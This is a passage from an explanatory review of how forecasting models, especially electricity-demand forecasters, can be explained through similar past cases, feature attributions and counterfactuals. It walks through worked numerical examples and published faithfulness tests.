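where F is the foundation model's forecast, C is a weighted combination of what followed 20 past cases, and g is a number between 0 and 0.5 that a small network chooses each time. Suppose F is 20,000 megawatts, C is 21,000 and g is 0.3. The corrected forecast is 20,300. The system then averages this with a second forecast, which corrects F using the model's recent errors. If that one is 19,900 and both get equal weight, the final forecast is 20,100, and the 20 cases have contributed 150 megawatts to it.

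Those cases explain only the 150 megawatts, and the 20,000 is as opaque as before. An engineer who saw them next to the final forecast could easily think they explained all of it. Because g never exceeds 0.5, the cases can move the foundation model's forecast at most halfway towards their own. The system uses part of Chronos to find the cases whichever model makes the forecast, so they are not neighbours in the forecaster's own representation. The design does improve accuracy, with lower errors in all 45 combinations of five models and nine datasets.

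*ICI-Time* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) treats forecasting as image completion. It draws the most similar past window and its continuation as two charts side by side, and below them the present window next to a blank space. A vision model trained to complete images fills in the blank, and software converts the new chart back into numbers. The model is not trained on time series, so the past window and its continuation have to serve as an example of the task.

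### When a fetched case goes unused

Passing a case to a model doesn't guarantee that the model uses it. Tire and colleagues tested this with artificial series of 60 values, scrambled so that the first 30 gave no usable clue to the last 30. They then gave three sizes of Chronos a copy of the same window with its true continuation. The two larger models, Small and Base, could reproduce the continuation, but the smallest, Mini, failed even with no noise.

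On real data, RAF still reduced Mini's errors by about 5% to 8% on average. Smooth real series may be easier for Mini to copy than scrambled ones. But the retrieved case could also have helped in other ways, for example by giving the model a longer input from which to estimate typical swings. Better accuracy therefore doesn't prove that a model followed the case.

Some models don't use the retrieved case. When Tire and colleagues added retrieved segments to the input of boosted trees, the errors on three of eight datasets stayed the same to three decimal places. The trees used values from selected earlier steps, such as 1, 7 and 28 steps back, so on the datasets with windows of 100 values, the retrieved segment probably fell outside those steps.

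Other systems deliberately ignore or discount some of the cases they fetch. Windows that look alike can have very different continuations, and *Stationarity-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Time Series Forecasting* (2026) notes that earlier systems often give retrieval less weight when the evidence looks unreliable. *A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) describes one such system, Cross-RAG, which uses attention to select from the fetched cases because some may be irrelevant. This is sensible, but a list of fetched cases then shows what was available to the model, which may be much more than it used. *Beyond Extrapolation* (2026) warns that forecasters can also depend too heavily on the outcomes of fetched cases, especially if retrieval was part of their training.

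Nguyen and colleagues checked whether their vision model was merely copying the example. They report that using the example itself as the forecast gave worse results than the model's own forecasts, so the model was doing more than copying. This does not show how much the model used the example, but their tests with less data give some indication. When they cut the weather record to its first 1%, the mean absolute error for 96-step forecasts rose only from 0.232 to 0.242, although the search had far fewer examples to choose from. Either good matches were still easy to find or the choice of example made little difference. On one of the electricity transformer datasets, the same cut raised the error by 36%, so the examples probably mattered more there.

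### Changing what followed

A more direct check is to leave the matched window as it is, change what followed it, and see whether the forecast changes in the same way. Suppose the retrieved January day had its evening peak at 6 pm. The engineer moves that peak to 8 pm and runs the model again. If the forecast peak also moves to 8 pm, the model was following the case. If it stays at 6 pm, the case had no influence on it, however similar the two weeks look. A partial shift would mean the case was one influence among several.

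Changing only the continuation of the retrieved case tests the explanation's claim that the forecast looks as it does because of what happened next last time. Running the model with and without the case is less informative, because removing the case also removes everything else it adds to the input. *QuiZSF* (2025) makes this simpler comparison for one series and finds that the forecast is smoother with retrieval, which shows that retrieval made a difference.

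A few details can spoil the test:

- The change should be one of shape or timing. RAF shifts the fetched segment so that its end meets the present window, which would cancel much of the effect of simply raising the whole continuation by 1,000 megawatts.
- Many models rescale their input, so any large edit can move the forecast a little. The engineer should make an equally large edit to an unrelated stretch and compare the two effects.
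- If the input contains several near-identical days, a model that copies can switch to another one when she edits the first. She has to edit them all in the same way, just as she had to remove a whole winter at once to measure its influence on training.

With a correction system like the one in *ECHO*, she could calculate part of the answer in advance. If all 20 continuations were 1,000 megawatts higher and the weights stayed the same, the example forecast would rise by another 150 megawatts. But the weights would probably change, because the network that sets them also takes the continuations as input.

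No published study seems to have run this check on a forecaster. The closest is the artificial test by Tire and colleagues, who also added increasing amounts of noise to the perfect precedent. Forecasts became less accurate as the noise grew, which suggests that the larger models were using the precedent. But the noise altered both the matched window and the continuation, and they measured the forecasts' error against the true values, not the altered ones. A model that copied the noisy continuation exactly and one that stopped using it could therefore both have had large errors.

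## How past cases compare with feature attributions

Most feature attributions also work by changing part of the input and observing how the forecast responds. They show which parts of the current input mattered, but not which earlier periods are relevant.

### Three ways to share out a forecast

*Shapley values* come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. Suppose the New England network forecasts 17,000 megawatts for an average day and 20,000 for the cold Wednesday, and that the two days differ in only two inputs, the temperature and this morning's demand. To divide up the extra 3,000 megawatts, the engineer runs the network with every combination of actual and average values:

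| Inputs set to their actual values | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Neither | 17,000 |
| Temperature only | 19,000 |
| Morning demand only | 18,400 |
| Both | 20,000 |

The actual temperature adds 2,000 megawatts if she puts it in first and 1,600 if she puts it in second, so its Shapley value is the average, 1,800. The same calculation gives 1,200 for morning demand, and the two values add up to 3,000.

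With more inputs, the calculation averages over every possible order. *TempShap* (Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues, 2026) gives each hour of each variable its own share. Its weather data have 14 variables over 24 hours, which makes 336 inputs and 2³³⁶ combinations, so it averages over randomly drawn orders instead.

*Integrated gradients* start from a baseline input b, here the average day, and move in a straight line to the actual input x. The share of input i is

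(x_i − b_i) × the average of ∂f/∂x_i along the line,

where ∂f/∂x_i is how fast the forecast f changes with that input. (The integrated Jacobians in SimplEx do the same for a representation.) If the effect of temperature shrinks steadily from 2,000 to 1,600 megawatts along the line, its share is again 1,800. The two methods can disagree when inputs interact in more complicated ways. For a linear forecaster they always agree, because each share is then the input's coefficient times its distance from the baseline.

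A *local surrogate* is a simple model of how the forecast responds to changes in the present window, like the linear model that Widener and colleagues fitted. Its coefficients are the explanation. *TsSHAP* (Raykar, Jati and colleagues, 2023) uses a broader surrogate, a set of boosted trees trained to imitate the forecaster over its whole history from features a person can understand, such as last year's sales or the size of a discount. It then computes Shapley values for the trees. On weekly sales of jeans, the trees' forecasts differed by about 1% from those of a forecaster that repeats the last value, but by 10% from those of a moving average. The trees' errors tended to grow with the forecaster's complexity, so the imitation is likely to be worst for the models that most need explaining.

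### One forecast and two questions

One of the forecasting models that Raykar and colleagues explained repeats the sales from the same week a year earlier. If a shop sold 5,000 pairs of jeans in the first week of July 2018, the model forecasts 5,000 for that week in 2019. The researchers' method correctly identified sales 52 weeks earlier as the main factor.

The manager might ask whether the forecast would fall if she cancelled a planned discount. An attribution can show that it wouldn't, because it gives the discount no share of the forecast. Similar past weeks can't show this, because a search of the sales record would return the same weeks for a forecaster that uses discounts. Raykar and colleagues also explained such a forecaster, Prophet, on the same sales data, and the discount was the main factor raising its forecast.

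She might also ask whether she should expect to sell 5,000 pairs. Suppose the shop sold 4,000 pairs in that week of 2017. The forecast for July 2018 would then have been 4,000, which was 1,000 too low, and the new forecast may be too low for the same reason. She can see this only by looking at the earlier case and what followed it, because an attribution doesn't include past outcomes or the forecaster's past errors. But the data run only from 2017 to 2019, so she has one such case for each week of the year, and one error is weak evidence.

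### Which is easier to read

Attributions are easiest to read when the model has few inputs and a lot of data. An attribution such as "Last July's sales explain nearly all of it" is complete and useful, and it stays short however many weeks the record contains. Past cases become less appealing as the record grows, as with the bond forest and its 500 anonymous trades.

Past cases are easier to interpret than feature attributions when a model has many correlated variables and a short history of dated observations, as in the inflation forecasts. In a linear regression, the inputs' shares and the quarters' contributions add up to the same forecast, so an economist can pick the shorter list. The dates also help. *LGB+* drew heavily on 1981 to forecast the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates at the end of 2024, when the Federal Reserve had just begun cutting rates after two years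 of tight policy. A reader who knows what the Fed was doing in 1981 can judge that comparison more easily than the share given to one lag of one industrial index.

Attributions are even longer when a model forecasts several steps. With 336 inputs and 24 hours to forecast, Zhao and colleagues got 8,064 shares for a single window, one for each input at each forecast hour. They averaged these into profiles of when each variable matters, but on real data most of the profiles were nearly flat.

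### Correlated inputs

Correlation also makes the shares harder to interpret. For example, a model might forecast demand from the mean of two identical thermometer readings, on a day when cold weather adds 2,000 megawatts. Replacing one reading with that thermometer's average makes the forecast 1,000 megawatts too low, a squared error of 1 million. Replacing both makes it 2,000 too low, a squared error of 4 million. If we score each thermometer by the error from removing it alone, the two scores add up to 2 million, half the error from removing both. Shapley values fix this by averaging over the order of removal. Removing a thermometer adds 1 million to the squared error if it goes first and 3 million if it goes second, so each gets 2 million.

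Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in an artificial test with two nearly identical inputs. Removing one input at a time credited the pair with 50% of its joint value, while their Shapley method credited it with 104%. But Shapley values do not always solve this problem. When the researchers treated each variable's whole history as a single unit, the pair got about three and a half times its joint value, divided unevenly between the two copies and differently from run to run. Past cases have a similar problem, since removing one of two nearly identical cold days hardly changes a fitted model.

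*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026), a paper from July 2026, makes a stronger charge, that some attributions cannot tell whether a model uses an earlier value at all. Its argument needs only two inputs, yesterday's demand and today's, both measured from their averages. They are correlated:

today = δ × yesterday + noise.

The first model uses only the last value, and the second uses the earlier one as well:

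f₁ = β × today

f₂ = β × today + γ × yesterday.

The score for yesterday's demand is its *marginal influence*, which is how far the expected forecast moves from its average when we know only yesterday's demand. We average the size of this move over all days, regardless of its direction. The score is |βδ| times the typical size of yesterday's deviation for the first model and |βδ + γ| times that size for the second, so the two scores are identical if γ = −2βδ.

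Suppose β = 1, δ = 0.5 and γ = −1, and demand yesterday was 1,000 megawatts above average. Today's demand will be 500 megawatts above average, plus noise. The first model's expected forecast is 500 above average, and the second's is 500 − 1,000 = −500, or 500 below average. Both forecasts differ from average by 500, so yesterday's demand gets the same score in a model that uses it and one that doesn't.

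The exact tie is a special case, and keeping the plus and minus signs would break it. The more general problem is that yesterday's demand gets a positive score in the first model for any nonzero β and δ, although that model never uses it. This proof covers scores that depend on one input alone. The paper extends the conclusion to Shapley methods, but its own experiment does not support this. KernelSHAP and TimeSHAP, two common Shapley methods, correctly gave the earlier value a score of zero in the first model and scores of 0.42 and 0.22 in the second. ShapTime, another Shapley method, failed, with scores of 1.27 and 1.60. The paper also counts TS-MULE, a local surrogate method, as a failure, although most readers could easily tell its scores of 0.01 and 0.40 apart.

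All of these methods failed on a third model, as did all four gradient methods in the test. Here today's demand is always exactly δ times yesterday's, with no noise, and the model is

f₃ = β × today + γ × (today − δ × yesterday).

The bracket is always zero, so the third model's forecasts match the first's on any data that can occur. The attribution methods still assigned yesterday's demand a share because they tested combinations of values that never occur. Whether that is a mistake depends on what the engineer wants to know. If a meter broke and the two values stopped moving together, the third model's forecast would depend on yesterday's reading, and she might find the warning useful.

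Two methods designed for time series, FIT and WinIT, replace a missing value with one that is likely given the others. They correctly gave the earlier value no credit in the third model, but they also gave it none in the second model, where that value matters.

A search for similar days in the raw record would do worse, because it returns the same days for all three models. But the engineer can use the record to tell the first two models apart. She can find two past windows with the same last value but different earlier ones, and run the model on both. Of the two models, only the first gives equal forecasts. Both windows occurred, so neither input is impossible. For the third model no such pair exists, so she cannot settle the question from the record.

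### Tests that delete the important values

The usual check on an attribution is to remove the values it ranks highest and see whether the forecast changes. Li and colleagues, in their NVExplain paper of August 2026, ran this check on forecasts by MOMENT for 72 steps ahead. They ranked the latest 128 values of each window, replaced the top-ranked ones with the dataset's average and measured the change in the forecast at each step. A step passed if the change was at least a set fraction of the original forecast, and if it also exceeded, by a set margin, the change from replacing randomly chosen and bottom-ranked values. These are the percentages of steps that passed:

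| Method | Electricity transformers | Flu | Weather | Exchange rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 13.9 | 17.0 | 7.4 | 17.3 |
| Attention weights | 21.8 | 15.6 | 54.2 | 13.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 83.8 | 76.1 | 48.5 | 83.8 |
| TimeSHAP | 99.1 | 44.4 | 64.8 | 67.6 |
| NVExplain | 99.1 | 67.1 | 96.3 | 88.9 |
| NVExplain with local surrogates | 96.8 | 50.6 | 72.1 | 59.9 |

With the same forecasting model, TimeSHAP passed at almost every step on the transformer data but at fewer than half on the flu data, so a good result on one series doesn't guarantee a good result on another. Attention weights did about as badly as a random ranking on two of the four datasets. Li and colleagues present the version of their method with local surrogates as the more readable one, but adding the surrogates lowered the pass rate on every dataset.

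NVExplain had or shared the best result on three datasets, but that may be due more to the test than to the method. Its score for each past value is a running total of how far MOMENT's representation moved as the window slid forward. No term in that total can be negative, so the published formula ranks the values in order of age for every window. The published chart for the weather data shows the most weight on the newest values. If the code follows the formula, a rule that always picked the newest values, without using the model, would pass the test just as often.

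The result also depends on what replaces the deleted values. Zhao and colleagues deleted inputs in order of importance and tracked how quickly accuracy fell, in 27 runs over three datasets and three types of model. They compared their ranking with that of PAX-TS, a method that disturbs small parts of the input and records how the forecast changes. Their ranking did better in 24 of the 27 runs when averages replaced the deleted values, but in only 3 when the replacements were estimated from the remaining values. They don't explain the reversal, but one likely reason is that estimates from correlated neighbours restore much of the deleted information.

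Replacing values with averages is questionable because it can produce a window unlike anything the model saw in training, such as a January evening with a sudden hour of average demand. In *TimeSAE*, Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) argue that such inputs make many explanations less faithful. Their method instead breaks a series into learned patterns, changes one and rebuilds a complete series that stays close to real data. Another limit of Zhao and colleagues' method is that the engineer can use it only after Wednesday's demand is known, because it divides up the reduction in the forecast's error.

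### Building the attribution into the forecaster

Another option is a model that can use only the inputs it displays. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations*, built one in July 2026 called IB-Forecast. It works in four steps:

1. Remove the window's average level and scale, and subtract a learned seasonal pattern such as the daily cycle.
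2. Cut what remains into short blocks, and let a small network open or close a gate on each.
3. Forecast from the open blocks alone, with the closed ones set to zero.
4. Add back the seasonal pattern, scale and level.

In the main tests of the explanations, between 14% and 20% of the blocks were open. The squared error averaged 0.344 over five datasets, compared with 0.343 for the best opaque model, so the restriction barely reduced accuracy.

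Zheng and colleagues scored each explanation by measuring how far the forecast moved when they deleted the selected blocks, then subtracting how far it moved when they kept only those blocks. They scaled both numbers so that 1 is the effect of deleting everything. On one of the transformer datasets, IB-Forecast's own selection scored 0.95 (1.019 − 0.069), while integrated gradients, applied to the same model, scored 0.57.

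Two other forecasters that display the importance of their inputs, the Temporal Fusion Transformer and PatchDecomp, had negative scores on two of three datasets, meaning that keeping only their top-ranked inputs changed the forecast more than deleting them did. But a faithful explanation can still score low, because the measure gives higher scores to models that concentrate on a few inputs. DLinear is a linear model whose attributions are exact, yet it scored only 0.39 on the transformer data because every part of the input window contributes a little to its forecasts.

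The guarantee in IB-Forecast also covers only which blocks enter the forecast directly. Those blocks make up a fifth of the window, but the level and scale come from every value, and the network that sets the gates processes all the blocks before closing most of them. A closed block can therefore still affect which others are open. An engineer would know exactly which departures from the usual pattern went into a forecast of 20,000 megawatts for tomorrow, but not why the model selected them.

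### What would have to change

A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change to the input that would produce a different forecast. The engineer might ask how last week would have had to differ for the model to forecast a peak below 19,000 megawatts tomorrow. She could answer with a real earlier week for which the model forecasts a peak below that level, or with an altered copy of last week's data.

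*Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Forecasting* (Wang, Miliou and colleagues, 2023) compared constructed windows with real past ones. Its method, ForecastCF, constructs a window by starting from the present one and repeatedly making small changes to its values that move the forecast towards a chosen band. The main measure is the *validity ratio*, the share of forecast steps that end up inside the band. For a recurrent network forecasting 12 months of banking data, constructed windows scored 0.781, or about nine months out of 12, and real past windows scored 0.474, or fewer than six. Constructed windows scored higher in all 24 combinations of model and dataset, by between 0.02 and 0.66.

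The comparison put the real windows at a disadvantage, because Wang and colleagues picked the window whose *recorded* continuation was closest to the middle of the band but scored the *model's* forecast from it. A past week followed by a peak of 18,500 megawatts would count as a failure if the model forecast 19,600 for it. Voets, Tercan and colleagues (2026), in *ConTex*, used a fairer rule. They took the nearest real window whose forecast met the target or, if none did, the one that came closest. They also object that the bands in ForecastCF depend on the present window, which makes some targets easy to reach, so they set their own bands from the overall spread of the model's forecasts. Even so, their constructed windows had the best validity in all 16 combinations they tried.

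Real windows also differ far more from the present window than constructed ones do. On the banking data, they were about nine times as far away, and only 2% of their values were close to the originals, compared with 53% for the constructed windows. The search for real windows ignored the present one, so a search that took it into account could narrow the gap. But a real week will nearly always differ from the present one in many ways at once, so the engineer can't tell which differences lowered the forecast.

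In return, the engineer gets a week that really happened. Delaney, Greene and Keane (2020), in *Instance-based Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Classification*, found that freely constructed heartbeats often contained erratic spikes. As a compromise, their own method takes a real series that the classifier puts in another class and copies its most influential stretch into the present series, lengthening the stretch until the class changes. One test for unrealistic data flagged 50% of the freely constructed heartbeats and 16% of theirs. Nobody seems to have tried this compromise on forecasts. A real week also has a date and a recorded outcome, so the engineer can check whether demand stayed low.

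Some realistic changes, such as a change in the weather, are outside anyone's control. *Counterfactual Explanation for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting with Exogenous Variables* (Kinjo, 2025) lets the user exclude these and restrict the changes to variables such as advertising. *Navigating Time's Possibilities* (2026) uses a genetic algorithm to search for plausible changes to several series at once. The algorithm repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates so far.

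A counterfactual describes how the model would respond, which can differ from what would happen in the world. Wang and colleagues give the example of a product's sales over the past 14 days, and suggest that a marketing campaign could produce the higher sales that would raise the forecast. A network that has learned that high sales tend to continue would forecast higher sales after such a campaign. But if the campaign only persuades customers to buy a week early, sales will fall once it ends. Earlier campaigns in the sales record would show whether that had happened before.

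## Testing whether the cases reflect the model's reasoning

Suppose two forecasters receive the window (10, 12, 14). One repeats the last value and forecasts 14. The other adds the last increase of 2 again and forecasts 16. Searching the raw history returns the same neighbours for both, so those neighbours can't be used to tell which rule produced a forecast.

Suppose the history holds three past windows:

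| Past window | Distance from (10, 12, 14) | Forecast by repeating | Forecast by trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| (11, 13, 15) | 1.7 | 15 | 17 |
| (16, 16, 16) | 7.5 | 16 | 16 |
| (18, 16, 14) | 8.9 | 14 | 12 |

The raw search returns (11, 13, 15) for both forecasters. If we compare windows by the one number each forecaster computes, the closest match is (18, 16, 14), which is falling, for the repeating forecaster and (16, 16, 16), which is flat, for the trend forecaster. These matches are more faithful than (11, 13, 15) because they show which differences between windows do not matter to each rule, though most readers would find them odd precedents for a rising window.

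### Three minimum requirements

Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, proposed three tests that any measure for choosing similar training cases should pass. They tried 14 measures on classifiers of images, text and tables, using six datasets, and repeated each test ten times, usually with 500 new inputs each time.

The *model randomisation test* comes from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), which applied it to feature attributions. Hanawa and colleagues ranked all the training cases by their relevance to a new input, first using the trained model and then using a version with random internal numbers. A correlation near 1 between the two rankings means the relevance measure does not depend on what the model learned.

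The *identical class test* checks whether the top-ranked training case belongs to the class that the model predicted. An image of a dog would fail as the explanation for classifying an image as a cat. For the *identical subclass test*, Hanawa and colleagues randomly merged the original classes into two large ones, trained the model on those, and checked whether the top-ranked case came from the same original class as the image being explained. If cats and frogs are both labelled "animals", an image of a frog is a poor explanation for classifying an image of a cat as an animal.

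These are some of the results, with the average share of inputs that passed the two class tests:

| Measure | Randomisation test | Same class | Same subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between raw inputs | Failed | 0.615 | 0.644 |
| Distance in the last layer | Passed | 0.880 | 0.631 |
| Cosine similarity across all layers | Failed | 0.871 | 0.738 |
| Influence functions | Passed | 0.372 | 0.309 |
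| Influence functions, ignoring length | Passed | 0.779 | 0.659 |
| Cosine similarity of gradients | Passed | 0.996 | 0.753 |

The last measure compares the directions of two cases' gradients, which influence functions also use. Hanawa and colleagues recommend this measure because it did best overall.

The randomisation test had a lenient threshold. Distance in the last layer passed, even though its two rankings had a correlation of 0.62 on one dataset. Distance across all layers failed, with a correlation of 0.78 on the same dataset. The correlations are probably this high partly because even random layers tend to keep similar inputs close together, so an untrained network can still return neighbours that look sensible.

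### Why passing is not enough

If a similarity measure fails the randomisation test, the neighbours it picks are not evidence of what the model learned, because an untrained model would give much the same ones. Passing shows only that the ranking depends on the model in some way. For example, an analyst could shuffle the past windows using the network's internal numbers as the random seed. The resulting ranking would be useless, but it would pass easily because any change to those numbers would produce a completely different order.

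*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) raises a similar objection, that feature attributions can score well by including random factors. It also finds that randomising a network's upper layers leaves some of its activity almost unchanged, so even a faithful explanation should stay partly the same. *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022), which applied the test to attributions for time series, cites evidence that the test's result depends on the data and shouldn't be the only basis for comparing methods.

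A random network is also easy to tell apart from a trained one. The New England engineer could instead compare two well-trained networks, one that takes temperature as an input and one that doesn't. If a measure returns the same past days for both, it misses a difference she knows exists.

The two class tests measure plausibility rather than faithfulness. Hanawa and colleagues intended this, because they wanted to rule out explanations that users would find illogical. Distance between raw inputs uses nothing from the model, but it did slightly better on the subclass test than distance in the last layer.

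Influence functions did badly on the class tests because their scores grow with the length of a training case's gradient. A few cases with very long gradients ranked highest for many inputs, regardless of class. Ignoring gradient length raised the score on the identical class test from 0.372 to 0.779. But those cases may have had a large effect on the model, as an extremely unusual winter day might on a model that forecasts demand. The low score shows that they make poor precedents, but the test doesn't measure whether the influence estimates were right.

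### The label inside the gradient

The score of 0.996 owes a lot to how the measure works. For logistic regression, a simple classifier, Hanawa and colleagues show that

cosine similarity of gradients = cos(r, r′) × cos(x, x′),

where x and x′ are the two inputs. The list r holds the model's probability for each class, minus 1 for the class on the label. For a new input, the predicted class takes the place of the label.

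Suppose a model chooses between two classes, A and B, and gives a new input an 80% chance of being A. Then r is (0.8 − 1, 0.2), or (−0.2, 0.2). For a training case labelled A, to which the model gives a 90% chance of being A, r′ is (−0.1, 0.1), which points in the same direction as r, so the cosine is 1. For a training case labelled B, to which the model gives a 30% chance of being A, r′ is (0.3, −0.3), and the cosine is −1. With two classes, the cosine is always 1 when the labels match and −1 when they differ. If the inputs are all positive numbers, such as pixel brightness, every case with the matching label therefore ranks above every case with the other label, even if the model has learned nothing.

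With more classes, the top-ranked case isn't guaranteed to have the predicted class, but the formula still makes a match more likely. On one ten-class image dataset, logistic regression classified only 35% of images correctly, yet the top-ranked case by cosine similarity of gradients had the predicted class practically every time. When cases were ranked by cosine similarity of the raw images, the top one had the predicted class 26% of the time.

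The subclass test is a fairer comparison, because the merged labels don't identify the original classes. In that test, Hanawa and colleagues found that the label part of the formula did about as well as guessing. The full measure scored 0.753, only slightly better than the 0.738 for cosine similarity across all layers.

Favouring cases with the predicted label can also remove a useful warning. If a network labels an image "cat" but the closest training images in its representation are labelled "dog", the user has reason to doubt the prediction. A measure that ranks those images lower makes the prediction look more reliable than it is.

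### Tests for forecasts

The randomisation test works unchanged for forecasts, since the analyst can rank past windows with both a trained and a random forecaster. The recommended measure is harder to apply because it uses the gradient of the error, and tomorrow's outcome is unknown. If the forecast replaces that outcome, as the predicted class did for classifiers, the forecast error is zero. With squared error, the gradient is the forecast error multiplied by the gradient of the forecast, so it is zero too.

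For a linear forecaster, a similarity measure that compares gradients of the forecasts themselves would fail the randomisation test. The gradient of the forecast with respect to the coefficients is just the list of inputs, so the measure would rank past windows exactly as cosine similarity of the raw inputs does.

Instead of the identical class test, the engineer could check whether the network gives a neighbour nearly the same forecast as the present window, but she has to decide what counts as nearly the same. A fixed percentage of the forecast, like the one Li and colleagues used to test attributions, could be too easy to pass for electricity, because the forecasts for any two January Wednesdays may be close. A better test is whether forecasts for the nearest windows are closer to the present forecast than forecasts for windows picked at random from the same season and weekday. For the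 old windows, she should use the network's forecasts rather than recorded values, such as the recorded weather used in the error test for CBR-foX.

Even this test favours choosing cases by distance in the last layer, because windows that are very close in that layer get similar forecasts whenever the network's last step is linear.

The subclass test requires windows with similar forecasts but different causes, such as the hot Sunday and the mild Tuesday that were both forecast at 16,000 megawatts. The engineer could label past windows as heatwaves, holidays and so on, and check whether neighbours share a label. Kim and colleagues did something similar with rain mechanisms. Because people choose the labels, the result would again mostly measure plausibility.

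Few standard tests exist for time series. *From Confusion to Clarity* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark for models that predict by comparing an input with learned typical examples, called *prototypes*. The benchmark automatically scores seven of twelve established properties of good explanations, plus two new ones. Monke and colleagues leave agreement with users' prior knowledge to user studies. They do not test completeness, because they consider it guaranteed when a model predicts from its prototypes.

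That guarantee sometimes covers only part of the model's reasoning. In *ProtoTS*, each prototype has two separately learned parts. The forecaster compares one, a list of numbers, with its representation of the present, and uses the other, a pattern over time, to build the forecast. A reader who sees the pattern knows what went into the forecast but not why the model matched that prototype to the present.

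### Predicting the model's behaviour

A stronger test is whether the cases help someone predict what the model will do next. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) applies this idea to language models' explanations of their own answers. An observer sees an answer, with or without the explanation, and predicts the model's answer to a slightly altered question. A faithful explanation should make those predictions more accurate.

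The earlier forecaster that turned (10, 12, 14) into 16 could be adding either the last step (14 + 2) or the average step across the window (14 + 4/2). An observer can't tell which from that forecast alone, yet the two rules give different forecasts, 15 and 16, for the altered window (10, 13, 14). The nearest past window, (11, 13, 15), doesn't help even if the observer sees the model's own forecast for it, because both rules give 17. A slightly more distant window, (11, 14, 15), does distinguish them, because adding the last step gives 16 and adding the average step gives 17. The most similar case is therefore not always the most informative about the model.

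For tomorrow's electricity forecast, the engineer could run the test like this:

1. Before looking at any past cases, choose some realistic alterations to the input, such as a temperature five degrees higher, a public holiday or lower demand last Sunday.
2. Ask one group of colleagues to predict the network's forecast for each alteration, knowing only its original forecast.
3. Give a second group three neighbours as well, and a third group three random days from the same season. Show the network's forecast and the recorded outcome for each day.
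4. Run the network on the altered inputs and compare the groups' errors.

The third group matters because any past day shown with the network's forecast reveals something about the network. The neighbours' similarity adds information only if they help more than random days do.

The result would still depend on how the test is designed. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (November 2026) shows that different criteria for faithfulness can rank the same explanations differently. It breaks each criterion down into a set of comparisons, a way to assess each one and a way to combine the results. In the engineer's test, neighbours might give the lowest average error, while random days might give the lowest worst-case error because those days included a holiday.

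Nobody seems to have published this test for forecasts explained by past cases. The study of INSIGHTS came close, because people had to recognise a model's predictions after seeing examples, but it did not alter the inputs. If a model copies earlier data, researchers can also test a prediction about its behaviour by changing the data that followed the matched window.

### Shortcuts that the neighbours share

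A model may rely on a *shortcut*, a signal that accompanied the outcome in the training data but has no dependable connection with it. Suppose a thermometer in New England sticks at −10 °C during every severe cold spell, and the network has learned to forecast high demand whenever the reading stops changing. For a new cold spell, the network's nearest neighbours will be earlier days with a stuck thermometer. Those days were all cold and had high demand, so they look like excellent precedents. If the thermometer later sticks on a mild day, the forecast will be much too high.

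The neighbours share both the cold and the stuck reading, so any sensible reader will attribute the forecast to the cold and miss the fault. To separate the two effects, the engineer needs the network's forecast for a day with only one of them, and she may have to construct such a day.

Similar past cases can also mislead readers if the model forecasts mainly from the day of the week and a holiday flag, but the neighbours shown were chosen for their similar demand curves. *On the Encoding of Calendar Features in Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models* (October 2026) describes a way to check this. It calculates Shapley values for four stretches of past values and for the calendar inputs, which show how much the model relies on a typical calendar profile instead of past values.

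Time-series models can learn very crude shortcuts. In *Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification*, Ibarra, Cantu and colleagues (2025) added a small spike at a fixed position to every training series in one of two classes. On GunPoint, a set of movement recordings, this cut a network's accuracy from 90% to 49%, about chance level. The spike clearly affected 24 of the 40 datasets they tried. Their detector, which looks for a single time step with unusually large average gradients, found the affected class in 19 of those 24 and raised no alarm on the original data. However, none of the models made forecasts, and the spike was a perfect clue during training and absent from the test data, which is more extreme than most real faults.

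Some shortcuts are invisible on a chart. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, trained networks that recognise birds by comparing parts of a photograph with prototypes from the training images. They compressed the training images for half the species. When they replaced a compressed test image with the original, which looks almost the same to a person, the networks' measure of its similarity to the prototypes fell sharply. The networks were partly recognising compression, although the explanation displayed parts of birds. A demand-forecasting model might similarly learn how one supplier's meters round their readings.

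Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether influential training cases reveal a model's reliance on shortcuts. They trained networks on dog photographs and X-rays to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. When the test image contained the signal, more of the top-ranked training images contained it too. But those images also belonged to the predicted class, so a defective network could do better on a test that checks only whether the top-ranked images match that class. Adebayo and colleagues warn that this gives "illusory confidence". When the test image did not contain the signal, the rankings from defective and sound networks did not clearly differ.

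Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how strongly they would recommend various networks, on a scale from 1 to 5. People who saw influential training images gave both sound and defective networks a median rating of 3, even when they knew about possible false signals. Adebayo and colleagues say it is unclear whether their findings apply to time series.

Other results are more encouraging. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) concludes that some explanations may detect shortcuts nobody knew about. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), researchers added a red square to training images of sheep but not of cows, and the network mistook a sheep without a square for a cow. A feature attribution for that image could not reveal the problem, because the image contained no square. The most influential training images, ranked by cosine similarity of gradients, were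 sheep with red squares. Past cases can expose a fault that attributions miss, though a red square is much easier to notice than a stuck thermometer.

### Similar cases left out of the display

A list of the best matches can be accurate and still omit what decided the prediction. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that uses five prototypes to tell royal penguins from emperor penguins. In two images, the best match is a royal penguin's beak, with a score of 8, so a display of only the best match would be identical for both. In the first image, the weighted totals are 115 for royal and 47 for emperor, and the network answers "royal". In the second, the scores for two emperor features are 6 and 7 instead of 1 and 3, which raises the emperor total to 137, and the network answers "emperor".

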